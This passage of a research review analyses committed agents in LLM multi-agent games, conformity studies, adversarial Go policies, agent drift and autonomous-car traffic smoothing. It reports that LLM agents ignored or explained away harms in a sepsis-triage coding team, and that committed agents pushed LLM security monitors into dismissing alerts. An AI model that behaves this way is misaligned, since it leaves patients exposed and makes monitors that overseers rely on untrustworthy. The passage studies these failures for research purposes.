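Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary agents were still free-riding. They asked each agent what it expected the others to contribute. Compared with agents in groups without committed members, ordinary agents in groups with two committed members underestimated the others' contributions by an extra 5 points and contributed about 4 points less relative to what they expected. But ordinary agents would fall short of their partners' average anyway, because two of each agent's nine partners contribute 100%. If the ordinary agents contribute 59% on average, each one's partners average 68%, a gap of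 9 points without any change in willingness to contribute. The two measured effects add up to the same 9 points, so they are poor evidence that the committed agents made the ordinary agents more selfish.

After round ten, each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers" and no committed agents, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Most reverted to self-interest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a cooperative norm. This may be right, but the test removed the committed agents and also changed the partners and the length of the game. In a single round, a contributed token returns only 0.3, so an agent that contributes only when it benefits from doing so would stop, even if its strategy had not changed. Testing whether cooperation outlasts a committed minority would require the same group to keep playing after the committed agents are removed.

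The sample is also small. Hu and colleagues ran each combination of conditions three times, with the models set to give their most likely answer, so repeated runs may have differed very little. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents that persistently defected.

### When the other agents hardly respond to the stakes

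Committed agents can change others' behaviour only if the others are responsive. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120 units (20 each if split equally), everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose what they have left with a probability stated in the prompt.

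Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Most also contributed when the risk was zero, although the money then protected nothing. The table compares these results with the models' behaviour when they played with five scripted partners who always contributed 4 and so reached the target without the model's help.

| Model | Units contributed at zero risk, playing copies of itself | Units contributed at 10% and 90% risk, playing copies of itself | Units contributed beside five partners who always give 4 |
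|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

The agents barely responded to the stakes, but most did respond to their partners. When partners gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk explained very little. Three models contributed less when their partners were generous, which is a problem for a committed cooperator. Gemini kept giving about 2 units a round until the group reached the target, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less from early on.

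By contrast, Hu and colleagues' agents contributed more. The difference between the two games' rules is a likely reason. Another token always adds to the pool in the public goods game, but it is worthless in the collective-risk game once the group has reached 120. This is the condition for crowding out in the volunteer models.

Even agents that don't adapt may benefit from a committed partner, because it can make up for their consistent shortfall. Qwen tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so six Qwen agents gave about 108 units and almost always missed the target. Replacing one of them with Grok, which gives about 35, raises the total to about 125. These mixed groups succeeded in most games, although the Qwen agents hadn't become more cooperative.

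Five Qwen agents supply 90 units, so a sixth agent committed to its fair share of 20 would not have been enough to reach the target of 120. It would have had to give at least 30. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent contribute 118 units if they all follow their usual pattern, and they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Replacing one Gemini agent with a committed agent that gave 22 units instead of 20 would have closed that gap. In tasks with a fixed target, it may be worth programming committed agents to cover a small shortfall instead of giving only their fair share.

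An agent can benefit from covering the shortfall. If it gives 30 units to save five Qwen agents, it keeps 10. If it gives nothing, the group fails and it keeps its 40 units with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. Giving 30 therefore leaves the agent better off on average when the risk is above 75%, though the Qwen agents keep more, at 22 units each.

A change of prompt can leave a group too far below its target for one agent to make up the difference. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Qwen's contribution at 90% risk fell to about 10 units. Five agents contributing that amount would leave the group 70 units short, and a single agent has at most 40 to give. Claude and Gemini still gave 20 at that risk, though they gave almost nothing when the risk was zero. These models' seemingly fixed cooperative policy is partly a response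 to how the operator describes the task.

### When operators copy what works

Agents that don't adapt during a game can still spread or disappear as operators replace them. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed groups to simulate imitation under the Fermi rule. In a population consisting of a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute least. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

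This is because the members of a group succeed or fail together, so the lowest contributor within a group always does best. With several groups, an agent whose group fails also compares poorly with agents whose groups succeed.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the population at 512 and varied group size. They told three models to write either "Collective" or "Selfish" strategies, first in words and then as code. Simulated users then copied the model and attitude of users who earned more. After 2,000 generations, small groups were doing much better than large ones. In the table, 0% and 100% are the lowest and highest total payoffs possible in each game.

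| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, which is 0.5 in a group of four but 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another, so a group that happens to contain only Collective strategies can visibly outperform the rest.

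Willis and colleagues didn't include users who refused to switch, but the Fermi rule can be used to estimate their effect. Suppose Collective strategies always cooperate and Selfish ones always defect in groups of 64. Defectors then earn more than cooperators by about a third of the range of possible payoffs. At β = 1, the selection strength in the simulation, full cooperation would need 39 committed users for every 100 ordinary ones. If a tenth of all users were committed, just over a quarter of the others would cooperate at any time. At β = 10, full cooperation would need 26 committed users for every ordinary one. As in the two-player models, a committed minority could therefore make much difference only if payoffs only weakly influence copying.

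Committed agents might do more by keeping conditional strategies cooperating within a game. In the public goods game, many of Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies behaved roughly as if they would cooperate when at least a third of the others had done so in the previous round. Welfare collapsed when the Collective share was around 40%. In a group of 64 with 16 such strategies and 48 defectors, each conditional cooperator would see only 15 of the 63 others cooperating and would stop. If unconditional cooperators replaced six of the defectors, each conditional cooperator would see 21 of 63, exactly a third, and would continue. Nobody has tested this with language models, but a few committed agents could plausibly make a large difference in this kind of setting.

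Selection can also favour cooperation if the rules reward it. In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026), six recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, in line with *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), whose title describes reasoning models as free-riders. Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms to the games. Binding contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation rose when higher-earning models became more common. Cooperation based on repeated play held up much less well when partners changed, as they often would on a shared platform.

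A mediator resembles a committed conditional cooperator that any player can delegate to. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns each 1, delegating earns 2 when the partner also delegates and never earns less than defecting. An unconditional cooperator earns nothing against a defector. If the platform offers a mediator that everyone trusts, an operator that wants its agents to set an example could commit them to delegating at no risk to itself.

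### Altruists who can change their minds

In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues' *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvested a shared stock of fish without being told how their actions affected their payoffs. Some started with an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one. Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. Agents could punish one another, learn from successful ones and vote on a shared rule.

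The altruists could change their beliefs, so the study tests whether a cooperative start is enough to sustain cooperation, not whether commitment is. The starting mix seems to matter much less than the choice of model. When fish were plentiful, the mix explained about 2% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the model explained 28%. When fish were scarce, groups of larger models lasted longer with an altruistic start, but groups of smaller models soon exhausted the stock regardless of the starting mix.

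When fish were plentiful, some altruistic groups of smaller models harvested so little that their members starved. An agent committed to taking a fixed small share could fail in the same way. Committing an agent to a rule, such as taking no more than the stock can replace, would be safer than committing it to a particular amount.

Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the system switched off. Groups that could neither learn from successful members nor vote on a shared rule lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn lasted about 18, and groups that could only vote lasted about 27. Copying, which committed agents rely on in the evacuation simulation, was therefore less useful here than an explicit agreement. It is an open question whether a few agents that always voted for a sustainable limit could bring about such an agreement.

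### A safety lead compared with a committed volunteer

Agents on the same team can also leave a job undone even when none of them gains by shirking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Catching nearly every case conflicted with a limit on spending.

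Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a share of the cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 for two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program and to fix problems they had found. Some agents ignored a problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

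Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the average gap disappeared. That figure may be too high, because the language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for each label, but the information that a program had missed many patients could still have affected what it labelled as an attempted fix.

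Appointing one programmer as lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system, increased the share of caught cases by about 26 percentage points on average, roughly back to the level of a single agent. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable across models. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably close the gap with a single agent. The lead resembles a committed volunteer because one particular agent is certain to do the job. In a second task, building a news recommender, a lead without the specification gave less consistent results.

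But the lead could change any file in the project, including other programmers' work. A committed volunteer has no such authority. If it finds that another firm's agent is draining the credit pool, it can use fewer credits itself or report the problem, but neither may be enough.

The programmers also failed to act for a different reason. Unlike the players in a volunteer's dilemma, they shared a goal and lost nothing by checking, but each had a narrow task and kept to it. The manager had the authority to solve that problem by clearly assigning the job. Among agents from competing firms, no one may have that authority, and an agent that knows it ought to act may still prefer to let a competitor do it.

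The published rates also don't show how the rest of the team reacted, because Srinivasan and colleagues recorded only whether any agent had tested the program. The lead could have raised that figure alone while the other seven programmers checked less than before. A closer test of commitment would be to give one programmer a fixed duty to run the finished system and post the results, with no power over anyone else's files, and then count how many of the others act on those results.

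## Adversarial tests of committed agents and the groups around them

A few committed agents can spread a harmful convention as easily as a useful one. A rival can also study the fixed policy of an agent committed to cooperation and learn to beat it. If the committed agent is a language model, it may drop its policy under pressure from its peers or over a long session.

### Agents committed to dismissing alerts

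In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 Llama 3.1 8B agents act as security monitors. In each run, every agent judged the same alert and could escalate it for human review or dismiss it. Each round had 12 random pairings, in which partners chose without seeing each other's choice. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the experimenters replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert and gave an expert-sounding reason.

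The prompt gave agents the same points as in the naming game for matching a partner's choice. This amounted to an instruction to conform, and no agent could gain by exploiting another. In the main scenario, a routine backup had triggered the alert and the evidence pointed to an innocent explanation, so dismissing the alert wasn't clearly wrong.

Magistrali and Shani forecast the effect of the committed agents before adding them. From the early rounds, they measured how often an agent dismissed the alert when it remembered zero, one, two and up to five dismissals by its partners. If ordinary agents dismiss at rate m and k of the 12 agents are committed, the chance that a remembered partner dismissed is roughly

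(k + (12 − k) × m) / 12

The forecast is the value of m that sustains itself, which is 0.599 with two committed agents. At that value, agents see dismissals 67% of the time, and agents with such memories dismiss 59.9% of the time, which matches m.

| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate of ordinary agents | Observed rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.537 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
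| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The row without committed agents comes from a later set of runs. For the other three rows, Magistrali and Shani counted any forecast within 0.05 as a success, which was generous, since guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed. But the forecasts had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.029 for that guess. In later tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts stayed within 0.05 but were consistently a little high.

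Five committed agents out of 12 raised dismissals from about 53% to 68%, without a sudden tipping point. A forecast based on tests of a single agent overestimated the group's normal dismissal rate by 18 percentage points. Before deploying committed cooperators, an operator could estimate their effect by applying the same method to the group's logs.

The effect also depends on which way the committed agents push. Magistrali and Shani published the full response curve for a similar alert with one minor log entry missing. On that curve, agents dismiss about 24% of the time when none are committed. Six agents that always escalated would lower this only to about 22%, whereas six that always dismissed would raise it to about 48% (in the experiment, it reached nearly 60%). Agents that remember no dismissals still dismiss 21% of the time, so committed escalators can hardly lower the rate. In a population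 that already behaves fairly well, a harmful committed minority may be able to change behaviour much more than a helpful one.

### When the committed agents leave

In the main scenario, Magistrali and Shani replaced six committed agents with new ordinary ones after either 5 or 30 rounds. After another 30 rounds, the average dismissal rate was 0.529 in the first case and 0.531 in the second, close to the original 0.529 and 0.543.

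In a smaller test, the researchers removed the committed agents without replacing them. The average again returned towards its old level, but in all four runs the six remaining agents later had another period of near-unanimous dismissal. Chance may explain much of this, because if six agents each independently dismiss 54% of the time, at least five of them will dismiss in about 15% of rounds.

The return happens because the agents respond only weakly to one another. In the fitted model, after a temporary 10-percentage-point rise in dismissals, the agents' responses sustain only about 4.7 points of the increase, then about 2.2, and progressively less after that. In such a population, cooperation induced by committed agents would also fade once those agents left.

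This happened even though the prompt rewarded matching. An agent that cared only about points would dismiss whenever most of its partners did. With the similar alert, agents that remembered four dismissals out of five still dismissed only 49% of the time. The prompt also included an instruction to make their own judgement, which may have limited how much they conformed.

### Populations that stay tipped

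De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) that some populations do stay tipped. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs". One agent at a time saw everyone else's current opinion and chose which side to support. Agents had no memory, even of their own last choice.

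Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B. For almost all models and opinions, one formula fitted the responses well:

probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(J × (m + h))]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. J measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for A. If J is above 1 and the preference is weak enough, the population has two stable states and can stay in the one that goes against the agents' preference. At J = 2, for example, this is possible if h is between −0.27 and 0.27.

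In one test, 35 committed agents joined 50 ordinary ones running on Gemma 3 27B. The ordinary agents switched from supporting "gender self-identification" to supporting "biological sex classification", and they kept the new position after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some opinion pairs, a committed group of less than 10% was enough to switch the ordinary agents' opinion. About 60% of the pairs had two stable states for Gemma 3 27B and for Gemini, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini.

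The two papers' findings are compatible. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the security experiment, followed the majority less than most of the larger models in De Marzo and colleagues' comparison. On the gender question, Llama populations returned to their usual view from every starting point. Magistrali and Shani also tried Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but their answers to the alerts varied too little for a forecast, so we don't know whether more conformist models would stay tipped in the security task.

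An operator who wants cooperation to last after its agents leave needs the other agents to be strongly conformist, but strong conformity also makes them easier to tip back into defection. Suppose 50 ordinary agents have J = 2 and a slight preference of 0.1 against cooperating. By the formula, about 14 committed cooperators would tip them into cooperation that lasts after the 14 leave, but about six committed defectors could then reverse it.

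The agents in this experiment also sacrificed nothing by holding an opinion. A temptation to defect would probably act like a stronger preference against cooperation, which makes two stable states less likely.

### Explicit rules and visible reasons

Magistrali and Shani also tested an alert that agents were explicitly required to escalate if a required audit record was missing. On its own, the model wrongly dismissed this alert less than 0.2% of the time. In a group with no committed agents, ordinary agents dismissed it 1.1% of the time. Adding six committed agents that dismissed it without giving reasons did not change that rate, but when the committed agents gave reasons, it rose to 4.9%. That increase could still matter if the threats are serious.

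This was the most effective protection in the experiment, but it works by making the ordinary agents more committed, so they would probably resist a helpful minority too. If a platform can give every agent a clear rule against overusing credits, it has less need for a few agents to set an example.

Letting agents see one another's reasons gave less clear protection. In a test with three committed agents out of 12, the dismissal rate rose from 26% to 47% when ordinary agents' reasons were hidden and fell from 43% to 41% when they were visible. Visible reasons had already raised the rate before the committed agents arrived, so the benefit during the attack was only 6 percentage points, much smaller than the changes suggest.

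A follow-up compared the same populations with and without six committed agents. It also replaced the reasons with random words in some runs, to check whether longer prompts alone made a difference. The last column counts runs in which at least five of the six ordinary agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row.

| What agents saw of ordinary agents' reasons | Dismissals without committed agents | Dismissals with six committed agents | Attacked runs with near-unanimous dismissal |
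|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 56% | 70% | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine reasons | 62% | 65% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 1 of 6 |

Seeing genuine reasons made agents less responsive to the committed minority but more inclined to dismiss the alert in the first place. Ordinary agents reached near-unanimous dismissal slightly sooner when they saw genuine reasons than when reasons were hidden, and much sooner than when they saw random words. Showing reasons can therefore help only if the reasons usually support the right action.

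A committed agent can explain its decisions without changing its policy, so showing its reasoning need not weaken its commitment. But rivals can use that reasoning to learn more about how the agent decides. The stated reasons may also be unreliable. In the experiments with visible reasons, about a quarter of ordinary agents' decisions came with either a rewritten explanation or none.

### Limits on well-connected agents

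A platform could restrict who may place agents at hubs, but capping each operator's share of interactions would address the problem more directly, because conventions in the naming game tipped when roughly one encounter in six was with a committed agent. With a cap of 10%, one operator would usually have too few interactions to tip a convention, although two working together could still do so.

The cap would have to cover messages as well as connections. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they observe, so a minority that posts more often can seem larger than it is. If five committed agents each post four times as often as 50 ordinary ones, they make up 9% of the agents but produce 29% of the messages. An operator could also get round the cap by registering extra identities.

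These limits reduce the committed agents' influence without changing their policy. They restrict helpful operators as much as harmful ones, so more operators would have to run committed agents to get the same effect. A platform could exempt agents it considers cooperative, but it would then have to decide which aims deserve extra influence.

### What Go programs show about fixed policies

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking programs won more than 97% of their games without playing Go well. The main attack leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. Human experts can learn the attack and use it without computer help, and it also works against other leading Go programs.

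The attacker could play the same frozen opponent any number of times. Rivals may be able to do something similar with a committed agent on an open platform.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on examples of the ring attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a new attacker and retraining the defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New attackers beat all three. The table gives results for the first two.

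| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Examples of the ring attack | Slight variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Examples of the ring attack | A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring attack adapted over the nine rounds | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring attack found by a separately trained attacker | 81% | Under 5% |

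The win rates fall when the defender examines more positions before each move, but the adapted attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of its games against a defender that examined 65,536 positions per move.

Newer networks look more promising, but the published results don't show whether they are robust. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the original ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% over 720 games that began from 24 known openings. They didn't train a new attacker against the improved network. This matters because Tseng and colleagues' first defence never lost to the original attacker but was beaten by a slight variant of it.

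KataGo gained transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries. Stronger play alone is weak evidence of safety, because the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a transformer program that played at close to superhuman level and was still vulnerable to the original attack.

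A rival needs no such search to exploit an unconditional cooperator, because it can defect every round. A conditional rule is harder to exploit, but how much harder depends on the rule. Suppose an agent retaliates only after two defections in a row. With T = 1.5, a partner that defects every second round never triggers retaliation, and earns 1.25 per round instead of the 1 it would earn by always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat with S = −0.2, the same partner would earn only 0.65.

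An operator can completely analyse a rule as simple as tit-for-tat, which nobody can do for KataGo's network. But applying the rule may require a language model to judge whether a partner has cooperated, for example whether a job was urgent enough to justify extra credits. A rival could then look for excuses that the model accepts, even if the rule itself has no weakness.

### What periodic updates give up

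Updating a committed agent periodically would protect it against known attacks. In the nine rounds of retraining, each new version of the Go program usually beat all the earlier attackers, provided it examined at least 16 positions per move. But a new attacker could find a weakness in the latest version, often with much less computation than the defence had used. An operator that updates its agents monthly might therefore leave them exposed for most of each month.

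Policy updates can also undermine the commitment. If an operator changes the policy whenever its agents lose money, those agents are in effect slow learners. Other agents then have less reason to rely on the policy, and a rival might deliberately exploit the operator's agents to get the operator to make them less cooperative.

It would be better to keep the agent's commitment fixed and update only how it recognises cooperation. For example, the agent could always help partners that kept to their share last week, while the operator improves how the agent detects false usage reports. The commitment then wouldn't depend on how much the agent earned, although its partners would have to trust the operator to change nothing else.

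### Giving in to other agents

An operator might mistake an agent with a firm prompt for a committed one. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which answered each question alone and then again after being told that several peers all disagreed. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 23% of multiple-choice questions and 71% of questions that required recalling a fact. For comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of trials.

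The choice of model matters because models differ widely in how often they give in to the majority. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. The larger of the two Qwen models gave in 39% of the time, more often than the smaller one, so a larger model isn't necessarily more committed.

Changing the prompts may not stop agents from conforming to their group. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a private belief that differed from the apparent view of their group. In some prompts, it also told them that others supported the group's view, or that they should try to fit in. Removing the statement about others' support reduced conformity by only about 3 percentage points on average. The DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi models conformed more than 83% of the time even without that statement or the instruction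 to fit in.

The agents also underestimated how many others privately disagreed with the apparent consensus. The true figure was 80% of the group, but the agents' average estimate ranged from 42% to 66%, depending on the model. A few agents that reliably said what they believed might help correct this, but only if they didn't conform themselves.

These experiments tested answers and opinions. A peer's disagreement can be a good reason to reconsider a factual answer, but it is a weaker reason to take more than a fair share of credits. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would abandon a cooperative policy, though they show that an operator should test its agents among uncooperative peers before calling them committed.

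### Drifting over long sessions

Agents can also drift from their instructions even when no one challenges them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the original instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. The paper also cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations got longer.

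How far models drift from their usual assistant persona seems to depend on the type of work. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), they drifted only slightly during coding and writing conversations of up to 15 turns, but much further in conversations about users' emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

Results from longer coding sessions are less reassuring. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models on such sessions and found substantial drift in some, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Compacting the session, which replaces earlier material with a shorter version, did not reliably undo the drift. Re-anchoring the models in their assistant role improved the scores of all 23. However, the main comparison gave every model a transcript from another model's session, so it doesn't show how far each would drift in its own work. A change in tone also doesn't necessarily mean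 that an agent would stop cooperating.

For a committed minority, a permanent change in policy is much worse than a brief lapse. Masuda's imperfect zealots worked well because they soon returned to cooperation. An agent with a 10% chance of lapsing in each round and a 90% chance of recovering in the next will follow its policy 90% of the time indefinitely. An agent with a 2% chance of lapsing per round that never recovers has only a 13% chance of still following its policy after 100 rounds. Regular reminders could therefore be worthwhile even if they don't prevent every lapse.

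### How much an agent should be able to change

Making an agent more resistant to peer pressure can also make it worse at accepting corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures resistance as how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity as how often it accepts a correct answer after making a mistake. The methods it tested improved one while reducing the other.

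Suppose a method raises resistance from 77% to 90% but lowers receptivity from 60% to 40%. It improves the agent's answers only if the agent is right in more than 61% of its disagreements with its peers. An agent with a simple duty, such as taking its turn at clearing dead jobs, might easily be right that often, but one that has to judge unfamiliar security alerts might not.

Conditional rules let an agent respond to others without abandoning its policy. However, the agent no longer commits to cooperating with everyone, and others may be able to manipulate it. For example, a false report that a partner has defected could make a conditional cooperator defect, while an unconditional one would keep cooperating.

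An operator could put the most important part of the commitment outside the language model. For a shared credit pool, ordinary code could enforce a fixed limit while the model decides how to use credits within that limit. The agent then couldn't take more than its share, however long the session lasted or however persuasive its peers were. But it couldn't exceed the limit in a genuine emergency either, unless a person or another system approved an exception.

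## Field evidence from highways, online markets and agent platforms

No published field test seems to have placed committed cooperative AI agents among learning agents and measured whether the learners cooperated more. The closest cases each lack part of that setup. On highways, cars with fixed driving rules have smoothed traffic, but the agents around them were people. In online markets, a seller with a fixed pricing policy can keep a learning rival's prices high, but the sellers then cooperate at buyers' expense. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers have measured who replies to whom, which gives an idea of how many others a committed agent might reach but not how they would respond.

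### How one car can damp a traffic wave

In dense traffic, one driver's light braking can cause a jam. Each following driver reacts a little late and brakes harder than the one ahead, until some cars stop. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards as a stop-and-go wave. A car that holds the average speed of the traffic can damp the wave. It lets the gap ahead grow when the car in front speeds up and shrink when that car brakes, so the drivers behind have less reason to brake.

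Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 m in circumference, in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They told the drivers to drive as they would in rush hour, close any gaps and not pass. Stop-and-go waves appeared within three minutes in every run. One car then switched to a smoothing rule, which was to hold a target speed whenever that was safe. Software controlled the car's speed in the first run, and a trained driver controlled it in the second.

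| Run and measure | During the wave | Best interval under control | After control stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software: standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Software: fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Software: hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 | 0.12 | 2.95 |
| Trained driver: standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 2.36 | 1.19 | 2.25 |
| Trained driver: fuel (litres per 100 km) | 21.8 | 17.0 | 21.6 |
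| Trained driver: hard braking (events per car per km) | 9.50 | 2.27 | 9.43 |

Over the whole time that the software was in control, fuel use averaged about 16.5 litres, a third less than during the wave. In the best interval, it was 43% less. The result also depended on the target speed. At 7.5 m/s, the controlled car matched the traffic. At 8 m/s, it kept catching up with the car in front and having to slow down, and a wave formed again. In a third run, the car estimated the right speed from its own average over the previous 38 seconds. Fuel use fell by 28%, but slightly fewer cars got round the ring per hour.

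The last column of the table shows what happened after control stopped. In the trained driver's run, hard braking was almost as frequent in the 109 seconds after control stopped as it had been before control began. The wave also returned after software control stopped, though it was weaker on average over the remaining 104 seconds. So controlling less than 5% of the cars could stabilise the traffic, but only while the control lasted. The other drivers had driven more smoothly because the car ahead of them did, and they didn't continue to do so afterwards.

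The ring also removed most of the social dilemma, because no driver could pass and exploit the gap ahead of the controlled car. That car lost no travel time either, since driving at the average speed covers the same distance in the same time.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested the idea in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 cars of three makes. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the cars' equipment in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. According to the US Department of Energy's record of the project, *CIRCLES*, the cars made up more than 2% of local traffic.

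A central program combined traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed. In 97 of the cars, a second program then set the ordinary cruise control's speed and its following gap, which could be roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. Lee and colleagues had trained this second program in simulation by reinforcement learning. Its reward included the average fuel use of a group of cars, so it was trained to be partly prosocial. On the road, it responded to traffic but gained nothing from getting ahead of other cars.

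The most detailed result concerns one of the 100 cars. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle to follow a Toyota through a traffic wave on a four-lane stretch. The variance of speeds was 52% lower up to 400 m behind the car than up to 1,400 m in front of it. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the traffic.

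The effect faded with distance. Variance was 22% lower behind the car than in front when averaged over the first kilometre, but 5% higher when averaged over 1,400 m. The 50% reduction over 1.4 km behind the car given in the article's introduction is inconsistent with its own table. The comparison also covers only one wave, and traffic behind a car may differ from traffic in front of it for other reasons.

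If one controlled car can smooth about 600 m of its lane, and a congested lane holds 40 cars per kilometre, then smoothing the whole lane takes one controlled car in 24, or about 4%. At 2%, roughly half the lane would not be smoothed. A 4% minority is small compared with most of the thresholds in the game models, probably because the drivers behind a slower car have little choice but to follow it or change lanes.

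*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 12–16% reduction in carbon dioxide emissions in the field, from *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* by Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), who developed the learned controllers. This estimate comes from an energy model, and the reduction was 35% in tests on recorded drives. Ji and colleagues also point out that the ring had about ten times as many waves per mile as a typical highway. The savings on the ring are therefore a poor guide to what the same car would achieve in ordinary traffic.

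### Whether other drivers exploit the gap

On a road with several lanes, other drivers can move into the gap that a smoothing car leaves. Ji and colleagues note that absorbing a wave can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 m). When cars left large gaps in earlier field experiments, other drivers cut in and impatient ones tailgated. Smaller gaps would be less tempting, and Ji and colleagues calculate that perfect smoothing with gaps capped at 0.1 miles could still cut passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 10–14%.

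If a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour, one passes every two seconds, so each car that cuts in front of the smoothing car delays it by about two seconds. Ten cut-ins on a commute would delay it by about 20 seconds, which most owners could tolerate. Losing the gap matters more, because the smoothing car has to slow down to reopen it.

In Nashville, another driver cutting in close ahead of the Toyota could also switch its controller off. The Toyota's driver then had to restore a suitable gap by hand before switching it back on. Drivers who cut in could therefore interrupt the committed policy itself, which free-riders in the evolutionary models cannot do.

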